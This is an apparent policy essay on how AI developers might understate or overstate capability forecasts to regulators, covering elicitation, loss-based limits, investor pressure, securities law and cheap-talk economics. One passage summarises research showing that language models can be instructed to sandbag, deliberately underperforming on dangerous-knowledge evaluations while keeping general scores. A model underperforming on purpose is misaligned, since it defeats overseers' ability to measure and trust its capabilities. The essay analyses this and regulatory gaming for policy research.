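The simplest way for a developer to understate a forecast is to choose which part of the range to report. Suppose its forecasters think a model will most likely score about 149 but has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 155 or more. If a rule requires "the expected score", the developer can report the median, 149, and stay below a threshold of 150. A regulator worried about catastrophes would care more about the 155. Both numbers come from the same honest analysis, so a rule that doesn't specify a percentile lets the developer choose one.

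A forecaster can also leave out later post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of a composite capability index. A forecast that covered only the first model would have been accurate for that model but ten points below what the company later achieved from about the same loss. The effect seems to be general, since Ivanov also found it in downloadable models, whether he measured their loss on code, web pages or other text.

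The choice of test conditions also affects the forecast. A language model usually does better on a practical task when engineers give it good tools, instructions and supporting software, a process researchers call elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. It describes the low-elicitation forecast as a "conservative estimate" because it assumes that nobody has optimised the system or given it extra computing time. This assumption helps a researcher avoid exaggerating progress, but a regulator who relies on it is likely to underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

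A company can decline to forecast where the law allows it, as California's SB 53 does. It can skip the small experiments that would reveal how fast a dangerous skill is growing, or describe its expectations in words rather than numbers. Where a law requires a number, a company can keep its forecasting team small and its methods crude. Its forecasts will then have wide ranges of uncertainty, which make a low figure easier to defend.

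### Motivated reasoning

Developers can understate a forecast even when everyone involved believes it. If people examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones, this motivated reasoning can produce the same bias as knowingly reporting a number below the best estimate.

Suppose a forecasting team has several reasonable methods, whose results average 151 with a standard deviation of three points. A single analysis has about a 37% chance of falling below the threshold of 150. Managers accept any result below 150, because it fits their plans, but ask for another analysis when a result is higher. If they allow up to two repeats and the analyses are independent, the chance of an exempt forecast rises to 75%. Real analyses share data and assumptions, so the increase would be smaller, but it wouldn't require anyone to report a number they disbelieve.

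Larger penalties for false statements would do little to prevent motivated forecasting, because no one has made a false statement. An investigator who read every email would find people checking their work. The four-part formula also fits poorly, since it describes a company that calculates the gain from understating, and a motivated forecaster usually hasn't done that calculation. A regulator would do more by asking developers to choose their forecasting method before they see its results, or to submit every forecast they made along with the one they chose.

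The two kinds of bias can mix. An executive who suspects that the true figure is higher can hire cautious forecasters, praise them for avoiding hype and never ask them directly whether it is higher. This lowers d further, because the people who sign the forecast are sincere.

### Warnings about AI developers

Most direct warnings about AI developers concern measures that are easier to check than capability forecasts. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may under-report training compute or not declare some training runs at all. They add that every legal definition of compute creates an incentive to design models that comply technically but avoid the definition's purpose. New training methods make this easier, since it is often unclear whether the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to train one model to teach another, should count towards the final model's total.

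*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how much an accounting choice can change a reported figure. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. According to Casper and colleagues, the company had improved V3 by training it on the output of a stronger model, R1, and the figure left out R1's cost. They expect "creative compliance" if laws adopt loose accounting rules, and they criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would exclude discarded branches of development from the count.

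DeepSeek had no legal threshold to avoid by reporting a low cost, so the case shows how much room it had to choose a number but is weak evidence of what a company would do to escape a duty. Customers and investors also admire a company that builds a strong model cheaply, but few admire one that expects its next model to be weak. Understating costs or compute can therefore please several audiences at once, so evidence about those figures may exaggerate how readily developers will understate capabilities.

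Casper and colleagues propose stricter accounting in response, with separate thresholds for cost and compute and itemised reports that an auditor can check. A developer that replaces expensive human-written data with machine-generated data lowers its costs but raises its compute, so two thresholds are harder to avoid than one. Some of their other rules depend on judgement. For example, they would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, but they acknowledge that this can be hard to separate from work that also improves the model.

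*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) raises the same concern about tests of finished models, noting that developers may want evaluations to understate what their systems can do. The paper shows that two leading models of the time could, when instructed, do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general questions. An auditor can try to recover such hidden abilities by training the model further, as Larsen and colleagues recommend for checks on pretraining loss. This requires an at least partly trained model, so it can't help check a forecast made before training.

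### Pretraining loss as a limit

Pretraining loss looks like a good way to reduce this room for choice. It is a single number calculated from a fixed text, and developers can forecast it better than individual abilities. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that leading developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go past a limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own measure.

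Lower loss means a better predictor, so a developer that wants to stay within a limit on loss wants its reported loss to be high. Compared with a capability threshold, such a limit gives the developer less reason to understate capabilities in its forecast, because it can watch the loss fall during training and would soon see that the forecast was wrong, but more reason to influence how the loss is calculated.

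The calculation depends first on how a model divides text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Developers usually report the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120 units. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. A rule that stops models with a loss per token below 0.80 would stop only the second.

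This difference already exists between companies. Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models seem closer to it. OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Adjusting for this particular difference does seem easy, since a regulator could measure loss per character, but the regulator would first have to know about the problem.

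Other choices are harder to correct. Larsen and colleagues ask what would happen if a company trained a model to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing words, rather than predict the next token. The company might also include training data that worsens the model's loss in a way an auditor can't easily undo. A company could have good technical reasons for any of these changes, and it may be unclear whether they count as evasion.

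Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to 凤凰网, they are as follows:

- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning.
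- A developer can make its loss figure worse at almost no cost, without making the model weaker.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions.

OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. Faisal reports a loss of about 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and just over 0.90 for o3, so a limit barring losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress if the pattern in downloadable models holds for the leading companies.

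On the third drawback, Kaplan cites Anthropic's own experience. The company has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could thus lead a company to obey the rule exactly while moving its work to a less well understood stage of training. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss a related proposal to restrict the compute that companies spend on improving AI, and try to prevent such moves. They want a definition that still works if companies "adjust or reframe their activities", and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

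The critics disagree about how much it matters that developers could manipulate loss. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could raise its loss while only trivially harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotaging the figure would be easy, but thought loss harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. Larsen and colleagues consider it less open to manipulation than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and support the proposal despite its flaws. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and developers to amend the standard over time. According to their account, Pachocki himself had named four difficulties: comparing companies, linking loss to tests that anyone can act on, allowing for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go.

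Kaplan would add other measures, such as a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These are closer than loss to the dangers that a limit is meant to address, but they require more judgement, since someone has to choose the tests, the elicitation and the definition of acceleration. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors within the companies, which would help. All these claims about manipulation are still predictions, because there has been no binding limit on loss for anyone to evade. Some of the people making them are executives of two competing companies, whose models would fare differently under different measures.

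### The missing audiences

The formula's main weakness is that it leaves out investors, customers and recruits, whom a low forecast may put off. S is the cost of a duty, and d and F describe what happens if an official proves shading. The formula therefore best describes a confidential forecast that only a regulator will read, made by a company that doesn't need to impress anyone with its next model. Leading AI developers are rarely in that position. Pachocki, for example, predicted further transformative capabilities in an article on OpenAI's public website that also called for limits on development.

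## The case that developers will overstate

AI developers get their largest sums of money from people who expect future models to be much better than present ones. According to the argument that developers will overstate their forecasts, this money outweighs the cost of almost any regulatory obligation, so developers will forecast high capabilities whenever someone who might give them money could hear the forecast.

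Investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion in May 2026, so a change in expectations that raised its value by 1% would have been worth about $10 billion to its shareholders. If a new model raises revenue by a tenth, as assumed earlier, an eight-week delay would cost Anthropic about $1 billion in sales. News of a delay would also lower the share price, but a company that looked only at these two amounts would rather overstate its forecast capabilities than understate them.

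### Investors

Investors buy shares in an AI developer mainly for profits it has yet to earn. Fortune (2026) describes "relentless demand" for the May funding round, in which Anthropic raised $65 billion, and reports speculation that Anthropic could reduce demand for OpenAI's shares by going public first. When two companies compete for the same money, each needs to convince investors that it has the better prospects, which encourages both to make stronger claims.

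Anthropic went public on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that some existing shareholders also planned to sell, so a higher price would benefit them as well as the company.

The prospectus, which describes a company to buyers of its shares, opens with very high expectations. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's belief that abundant AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and have a greater effect than electricity or the internet. This prediction is about AI in general and includes no date or test score. The business plan is more specific. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the plan depends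 on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

A pitch like this can influence a capability forecast without anyone ordering a change. A finance team preparing a share sale needs to project revenue, so it asks the researchers what the next models will do. Once executives have based a plan on a high forecast and shown it to bankers, a lower forecast from the same researchers would undermine it. The executives who approve the plan also approve what the company sends to regulators. The pressure is greatest on forecasts of how far AI will automate AI research, because Anthropic's investors are paying for that ability and Amodei wants the law to limit how fast companies use it.

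### Customers and computing contracts

A business that builds its software around one developer's models is also choosing a supplier of future models, though it can switch later. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A developer in this position has good reason to tell customers that its next model will be worth waiting for, especially when a rival has just released a model stronger than its current one.

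Makers of ordinary goods who promise a better product next spring risk losing sales of the present one, because customers may wait. AI developers face less of this risk. Their customers usually get the new model through the account they already have, so they lose nothing by signing up early.

Computing contracts also require high expectations, and they involve much larger sums. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that one of the smaller contracts, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel it. Suppliers build data centres years ahead, so a developer that wants them to reserve space has to persuade them that it will need the machines and be able to pay.

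However, a developer that signs such a contract loses money if its forecast is too low or too high. Anthropic acknowledges that it has underestimated its computing needs in the past, and warns that overestimating them could leave it paying for machines it barely uses. The people who decide how much to buy therefore need an accurate private forecast, whatever the sales staff say. The risk of bias comes after the contract is signed, when everyone involved would like to believe that future models will attract enough customers to keep the machines in use.

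### Recruits and governments

Leading AI researchers can usually choose between employers, and many want to work where the most capable models will be built. They often take part of their pay in shares, so a high capability forecast makes both the work and the pay look more attractive. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024, opened its launch statement with "Superintelligence is within reach" and closed by inviting engineers and researchers to join.

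Recruitment can bias forecasts upward even when forecasters give their honest best estimates. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a company that promises it, and some of them will later make its forecasts.

Some recruits care about the dangers of AI as well as a company's success. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. To hire such people, a company has to show that it takes the dangers seriously. Doing so gives it little reason to forecast low capabilities, though, because the dangers they worry about come from very capable systems.

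Governments also have more reason to award a developer contracts, speed up permits for power plants and consult it before writing rules if they expect its next model to matter to national security. But a government that expects this may also want more control over the developer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. The Pentagon has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about permitted uses rather than capability claims, but it shows that government attention can harm a developer.

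### Warnings as advertising

Some critics regard developers' warnings of catastrophe as advertising, since a product that could endanger humanity must be powerful. Others see a bid for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with freely available models. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The website AI Productivity describes two readings of Anthropic as defensible. One is a milder version of Sacks's charge, that the company's safety rhetoric serves "regulatory positioning and investor storytelling". The other is that Anthropic sincerely thinks it is the least bad actor in a dangerous field.

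Amodei answered Sacks's charge within days. He wrote that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose heavier duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer for small startups, but a less convincing one for a mid-sized rival just above the threshold, which would have to pay for much the same paperwork as Anthropic out of far smaller revenue.

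The prospectus can help test the advertising theory, because its readers were deciding whether to buy. Anthropic spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks, by Nolan's count, and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares anyway. That doesn't prove that the warnings attracted them, and companies have a legal reason to list dangers in a prospectus, since a shareholder will find it harder to sue over a risk that the company described in advance. Lawyers are probably responsible for much of the length too. In a comparison of filings published with Mills's article, Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but that of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, has 50,400.

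The wording is stronger evidence against the theory. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. If fear attracted investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to stress the danger in the filing. The company also warned that its cautious stance may bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Warnings about AI's dangers may still help with officials and recruits, who weren't the prospectus's main readers.

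A published warning can commit a developer to a high forecast, whatever the motive for publishing it. According to ABC News, Anthropic told investors that its best models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to build chemical or biological weapons, and that it expects future models to show them too. That forecast is unfavourable for a company that hopes to avoid safety duties, but Anthropic could hardly tell the EU's AI Office a few months later that it expected no such abilities. Securities lawyers add to the pressure to forecast high, because a company risks a lawsuit if it omits a danger that later appears but risks very little by listing one that never does.

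### Thresholds that move with the frontier

When regulators base a threshold on the leading models, a developer can sometimes reduce its duties by appearing more advanced. Erben and colleagues consider a rule that would keep the compute threshold at one tenth of the largest known training run, and warn that it could encourage "strategic information disclosure" by leading laboratories that want to influence the threshold.

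Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run, and that run used 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is then 4 × 10²⁵. The leading developer, which trained that model, also sells a cheaper one that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so both models are subject to the duties. If the developer reveals a secret internal run of 8 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold doubles to 8 × 10²⁵ and the cheaper model falls below it. The largest model always stays above the threshold, which is only a tenth of its own training compute.

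The developer in this example has disclosed a true fact. It would need to exaggerate only if it had no such run, and could do so only if regulators accepted announced plans as evidence. A leading developer might also prefer to say nothing, since a higher threshold would exempt any smaller rival whose model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its choice depends on whether it cares more about exempting its own smaller models or about keeping the obligations on its rivals.

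Regular reviews of a threshold create a clearer incentive to predict high. Erben and colleagues note that the compute used for frontier training has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator that reviews its threshold every six months should roughly double it each time. If the leading companies persuaded the regulator that compute would grow ninefold a year, it would triple the threshold instead, setting it about 50% too high. The overstated forecast would directly exempt models that the correct threshold would cover. Erben and colleagues add that developers could time their projects around the reviews.

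Another moving rule would have the opposite effect. Under a proposal by Lifland and colleagues, companies would have to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to serving outside users and 25% to safety work whose results they publish, and the government would adjust these minimums as it measured how capable the models were becoming. A company that seemed to be advancing quickly would risk higher minimums, so it would want to look slow. Another of their proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only once it was perhaps nine months old. A company couldn't get earlier access by overstating its progress, because the date on which a model finished training doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

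In Europe, a leading developer's boasts may benefit its weaker competitors most. The EU's standard is relative, so a mid-tier developer that wants an exemption can cite the leaders' claims to show how far behind it is.

### What securities law forbids

American securities law prohibits false or misleading statements to investors about important matters, but it is stricter about facts than predictions. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because no sensible investor relies on it. In a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic's sentence about every sector of the economy begins with "We believe", so shareholders suing over it would have to show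 that the company didn't believe it or had hidden serious reasons for doubt.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies further protection through a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and product plans. A company can defeat a private lawsuit over such a statement if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the shareholders can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) still advises companies that their projections must be made in good faith and must not mislead.

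According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the safe harbour covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it excludes initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had no statutory protection for the forecasts in its prospectus, though it has been able to use the safe harbour for statements made since it listed. Companies thus have the least protection when they have the most to gain from high expectations. Risk factors still help during an offering, because some courts apply an older doctrine under which specific warnings can neutralise an optimistic forecast.

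The gun-jumping rules also bar companies that are preparing to go public from promoting their shares outside the official process. In June, Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing in a few sentences that mentioned market conditions but not its models or prospects. The rules allow ordinary product news, so they limit what a company can say only partly and for a few months. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would welcome changes to the rules.

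Atkins has proposed a broad loosening of disclosure rules, but little of it had taken effect by the summer of 2026. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley, describes five recent measures, none of which would extend the safe harbour to initial public offerings. Only one was final in June, and opponents were still asking the commission to withdraw the others in late October. The finalized measure lets companies that settle a case with the SEC deny the accusations in public, which makes a settlement less embarrassing. One of the proposals would create tougher consequences for fraud, because a company under a court or agency order for securities fraud in the past three years could lose access to the quickest way of selling new shares.

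The SEC has punished exaggerated claims about AI, though the best-known cases concern products that already existed. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when human contractors did nearly all of the work. Investigators could check those claims against the companies' records. Deliberate exaggeration about next year's model is as hard to prove as deliberate understatement, so the law deters inflated forecasts less than it deters lies about existing products.

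### Public hype and confidential forecasts

The most serious weakness in the case for overstatement is that this pressure acts mainly on what a developer tells the public. Public hype is vague enough to fit many different forecasts, and the specific forecast a developer gives a regulator may be confidential. The claim that AI is about to transform every sector of the economy is consistent with Anthropic's next model scoring either 149 or 151 on a capability index. The hypothetical developer that trimmed its forecast from 151 to 149 could call the model its best yet in every sales meeting without contradicting its filing. Its investors would never see a confidential filing and wouldn't care about two points if they did. A confidential forecast near a threshold therefore puts the cost of the duty at stake, but not the $10 billion that depends on Anthropic's reputation.

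The separation fails when the public claim is also specific. Suppose the same developer had told investors to expect a score above 155 by the spring. If the model fell short, a shareholder's lawyer would want the regulatory file, because a forecast of 149 would suggest that the executives hadn't believed what they told investors. If the model scored above 155, the regulator would want the investors' presentation, because it would suggest that the developer had expected a higher score than it reported. A developer that gives both audiences a number has to keep the numbers close or be ready to explain the gap.

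A developer whose investor presentation gives a higher forecast than the one it files could raise the filed forecast to match, as the case for overstatement implies. But it would usually be easier to remove the number from the presentation. Investors may be content with a confident description of the future, and courts treat that more leniently than a specific figure.

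## The case that the audience decides the direction

A third view is that firms have no fixed tendency to forecast high or low, and that their forecasts depend on who will hear them and what those listeners can check. If so, a company will skew its forecasts in different directions for different listeners, and will sometimes be most honest when listeners who give it opposite incentives hear the same forecast.

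### How a second listener changes a statement

The theory comes from *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989). Economists use "cheap talk" to mean claims that are free to make, can't be verified and don't bind the speaker. In the paper's model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true, but two listeners don't. Each listener chooses an action, and her best choice depends on which situation is true. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener's choice.

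Suppose an AI developer knows whether its next model will be strong or weak, and a regulator will impose a duty if she learns that it will be strong. The developer then loses money by admitting that a model will be strong, but avoids the duty by truthfully saying that it will be weak. A listener can believe the developer only if telling the truth is in its interest in both situations. Otherwise the developer would make the same claim whatever it knew, and a sensible listener would ignore it.

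In situations 1 and 2, let v₁ and v₂ be the developer's gains when the first listener believes the truth rather than the opposite, and let w₁ and w₂ be the developer's gains when the second listener does. Honest private talk requires v₁ and v₂ to be at least zero with the first listener, and w₁ and w₂ to be at least zero with the second. When both listeners hear one public statement, only the sums matter, so v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ must each be at least zero.

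Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. The table illustrates them with invented amounts in millions of dollars. The first figure in each pair is the gain from telling the truth about a strong model, and the second is the gain from telling the truth about a weak one.

| Case | Regulator | Other listener | Total in public | Where listeners can believe the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | +5, +5 | Investors: +10, +10 | +15, +15 | Everywhere |
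| One-sided discipline | −10, +10 | Investors: +30, +30 | +20, +40 | In public, or with investors in private |
| Mutual discipline | −40, +40 | Investors: +60, −20 | +20, +20 | Only in public |
| Subversion | +10, +10 | Rivals: −30, +30 | −20, +40 | Only with the regulator in private |
| No communication | −40, +40 | Investors: +30, −30 | −10, +10 | Nowhere |

Under mutual discipline, the developer would always tell a regulator in private that its model was weak and tell investors in private that it was strong. In public, a developer with a strong model says so, because it gains $60 million of investor confidence and the resulting duty costs $40 million. A developer with a weak model would gain only $20 million by claiming strength, less than the duty would cost, so it admits the weakness. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants both a high bond rating and low wage demands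 from its union.

Opposite temptations aren't enough on their own to make a developer honest in public. In the table's last row, investors' confidence is worth $30 million whether the model is strong or weak, so the developer always prefers to avoid the $40 million duty. The developer will be honest in public only if investors' confidence is worth more to it when its model is strong. That is plausible, because investors who wrongly trusted a developer will find out when it releases the model.

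Publicity can also prevent honest disclosure. A developer that wants help protecting its next model's weights might tell a security agency in private that the model will be good at hacking, but keep quiet if rivals were listening. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less frank if the subject will read them, and summit meetings, where fully public talks might leave "only vacuous posturing".

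In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together, because the gains from honesty add up. But the model has only two types of speaker. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, adds a third and finds cases in which private talk conveys information and public talk conveys none. Capability scores can take many values, so a regulator can't assume that publishing forecasts will only improve them.

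In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this kind in a laboratory. Speakers shared more information in games where the theory allows honest talk, and adding a second audience changed the communication between a speaker and a listener.

A speaker may also prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee will stay while she thinks she has a reasonable chance, but the loser will leave if she learns the truth. The boss keeps both by remaining "inscrutable", even if both would believe a public announcement. An AI developer is in a similar position if investors will keep investing and regulators will hold back as long as neither knows how strong the next model will be. That developer won't volunteer a number, so public forecasting may discipline developers only where a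 law requires it.

A forecast that directly sets a legal duty isn't quite cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate the difference with an example from tax. During the inflation of the 1970s, many firms kept an accounting method that raised their reported profits and taxes, perhaps to show the stock market high profits. Their tax bill depended on the reported figure, whatever the tax office believed. The exemption in California's SB 1047 would have worked similarly, because a low forecast could have exempted a developer from its duties even if the regulator disbelieved it. The EU's exemption, which needs the Commission's agreement, is closer to the model.

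### Adding investors to the calculation

To add investors to the earlier formula, let B be the dollar value of the confidence a developer loses by publishing a low forecast. In the worked example, understating saves $40 million and carries an expected penalty of $12 million. If B is $30 million, understating costs $42 million, which is $2 million more than it saves. If the forecast is confidential, B is zero and the developer gains $28 million by understating.

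A larger B can also encourage overstatement. Another developer, whose honest estimate is 149, just below the threshold of 150, would gain $30 million of confidence by publishing 151 but take on a $40 million duty, so it stays honest. If confidence were worth $50 million, it would overstate. With these figures, developers on both sides of the threshold publish honest forecasts only if confidence is worth between $28 million and $40 million. A higher expected penalty for misleading the regulator would lower the bottom of that range, and a penalty for misleading investors would raise the top.

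The largest developers may well be above the range. For a company as valuable as Anthropic, a change of about 0.004% in the share price would change the company's value by as much as the $40 million duty.

But investors who would ignore a two-point understatement would probably notice a ten-point one, so publishing forecasts should deter large understatements better than small ones. A developer near a threshold, though, needs only a small one. Publication would work better there if investors came to see the threshold as a mark of rank, so that a company forecasting 149 seemed to admit that it had fallen out of the leading group.

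Investors can also learn to discount numbers that firms produce for regulators. Godsell's *The Market Valuation of Managed Earnings in a Regulatory Setting* studies American firms that ask for protection from cheap imports. Godsell notes that the dates and results of the investigations are public, so investors can learn when a firm has reason to report low profits. If AI investors assumed that any forecast just below a threshold was really a little higher, they would lose little confidence in a developer that gave a low forecast. If B fell to $10 million, understating would cost $22 million and save $40 million, so the developer would gain from it even if the forecast were public.

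### What rivals learn

Publishing a forecast also informs competitors, for example by revealing that a new training method works before anyone outside the company has seen the model. Suppose an honest public forecast would help rivals enough to cost the developer $10 million. A low forecast would then save the developer $50 million and cost it $42 million, so it would understate despite the loss of confidence.

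Farrell and Gibbons consider a firm that faces both a possible competitor and investors. If the competitor were its only audience, the firm would always say whatever discouraged entry, so the competitor would learn nothing. If the firm cares more about raising money, its public statements can be honest, and the competitor learns from them. If it cares more about keeping the competitor out, investors can't trust its public statements either.

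Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, study a firm whose choice of financing can reveal information to both investors and a competitor. The firm's profit depends partly on how the competitor reacts. Earlier work had concentrated on outcomes in which strong and weak firms choose different financing, revealing which they are. Gertner and colleagues find that both kinds of firm often make the same choice in every reasonable outcome, so observers can't tell them apart. A law requiring public capability forecasts might similarly lead every developer to publish much the same cautious range.

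As a compromise, a regulator could receive each forecast in confidence and publish it after the developer released the model. By then, rivals could test the model themselves, so they would learn less from the forecast. Investors could compare it with what executives were telling them when it was made. This prospect would discourage a developer from giving the regulator and investors very different figures, but it would do little to prevent a difference of two points.

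### Firms that want to look injured

Companies seeking protection from imports are one of the best real-world tests of this view. Trade officials may impose tariffs if foreign competition has injured domestic producers. They look for injury partly in the producers' accounts, so a firm that usually wants to report high profits has a reason to report low ones when it seeks protection.

Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, found that American firms lowered their reported earnings while officials investigated their cases for import relief. She examined accruals, the part of reported profit that isn't cash received or paid out. Accruals include estimates over which managers have some freedom, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Jones predicted each firm's normal accruals from its change in sales and its stock of buildings and equipment, then treated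 the rest as discretionary. Unusually negative discretionary accruals during an investigation suggest that managers pushed profits down.

The sample was small, and it didn't directly compare firms that needed investors with firms that didn't. *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) comes closer to testing the effect of a second audience. It covers EU firms that had accused foreign competitors of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. These firms also lowered their reported earnings around the start of an investigation, but those raising money from shareholders or lenders lowered them less.

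Welker described the study's preliminary results in QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. Officials compare an industry's profits during the alleged injury with those of earlier years. Unexplained accruals raised the firms' profits by about 1% of assets in the earlier years and lowered them by about 1% during the alleged injury. For a firm with €500 million of assets, the two shifts together would add about €10 million to the apparent fall in profits.

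The effect was stronger in private firms than in listed ones, which have share prices to protect. Investors seem to have weakened the effect without reversing it, since the firms studied still reported low profits on average. In the worked example's terms, B was above zero but usually too small to make honest reporting the better choice.

Two other results suggest that firms adjusted their accounts according to how officials would use them. The EU sets a tariff at the smaller of two figures, one based on how far the foreign firm has undercut prices and the other on the injury to domestic industry. Welker said that firms can probably predict which figure will apply, and that the manipulation occurred mainly where the injury figure would set the tariff. When officials later reviewed a tariff to decide whether it was helping, firms had reason to show a recovery, and they pushed their reported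 profits up instead of down.

If AI developers behave similarly, they will skew their forecasts most when those forecasts determine their obligations. They would have more reason to skew a prediction that could exempt a model from the rules than the dates they give under the EU Code of Practice, which don't trigger obligations by themselves.

Godsell and colleagues also found less manipulation when more firms joined a complaint, or when the firms were further apart. They attribute this to free-riding and the difficulty of coordinating, since each firm that manipulates is harmed by looking weak, while all of them benefit from the tariff. A joint forecast by AI developers would have few contributors, most of whom know one another well, so these obstacles would protect it from manipulation less than they would a forecast from a large industry.

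### When investors reward a low forecast

So far B has been a loss, on the assumption that investors dislike low forecasts. Research on company earnings shows that investors can also reward them. Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's profits, and managers influence those forecasts by releasing information, which is called earnings guidance. A company whose profits beat the forecast usually gains in value, so its managers may want the forecast to be slightly too low.

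*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) has a main sample of 53,653 company quarters from 1984 to 2001. The researchers subtracted the median forecast from actual earnings at successive dates before each earnings announcement. Forecasts made almost a year ahead were typically too high throughout the period, and analysts lowered them as the announcement approached. From 1992 onwards, the typical forecast ended up slightly too low, by about one cent a share. By then, companies were increasingly paying executives in stock options, and a 1991 rule change let executives sell shares as soon as they exercised their options.

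Richardson and colleagues then compared companies by whether their executives and directors sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after the earnings announcement. When they did, earnings had met or beaten the final forecast in 66% of quarters, compared with 54% otherwise. When the forecast at the start of the quarter was too high, analysts had lowered it to a level the company could meet in 27% of cases with net insider selling and 21% without. Companies that issued new shares around the time of the announcement were also more likely to meet or beat forecasts.

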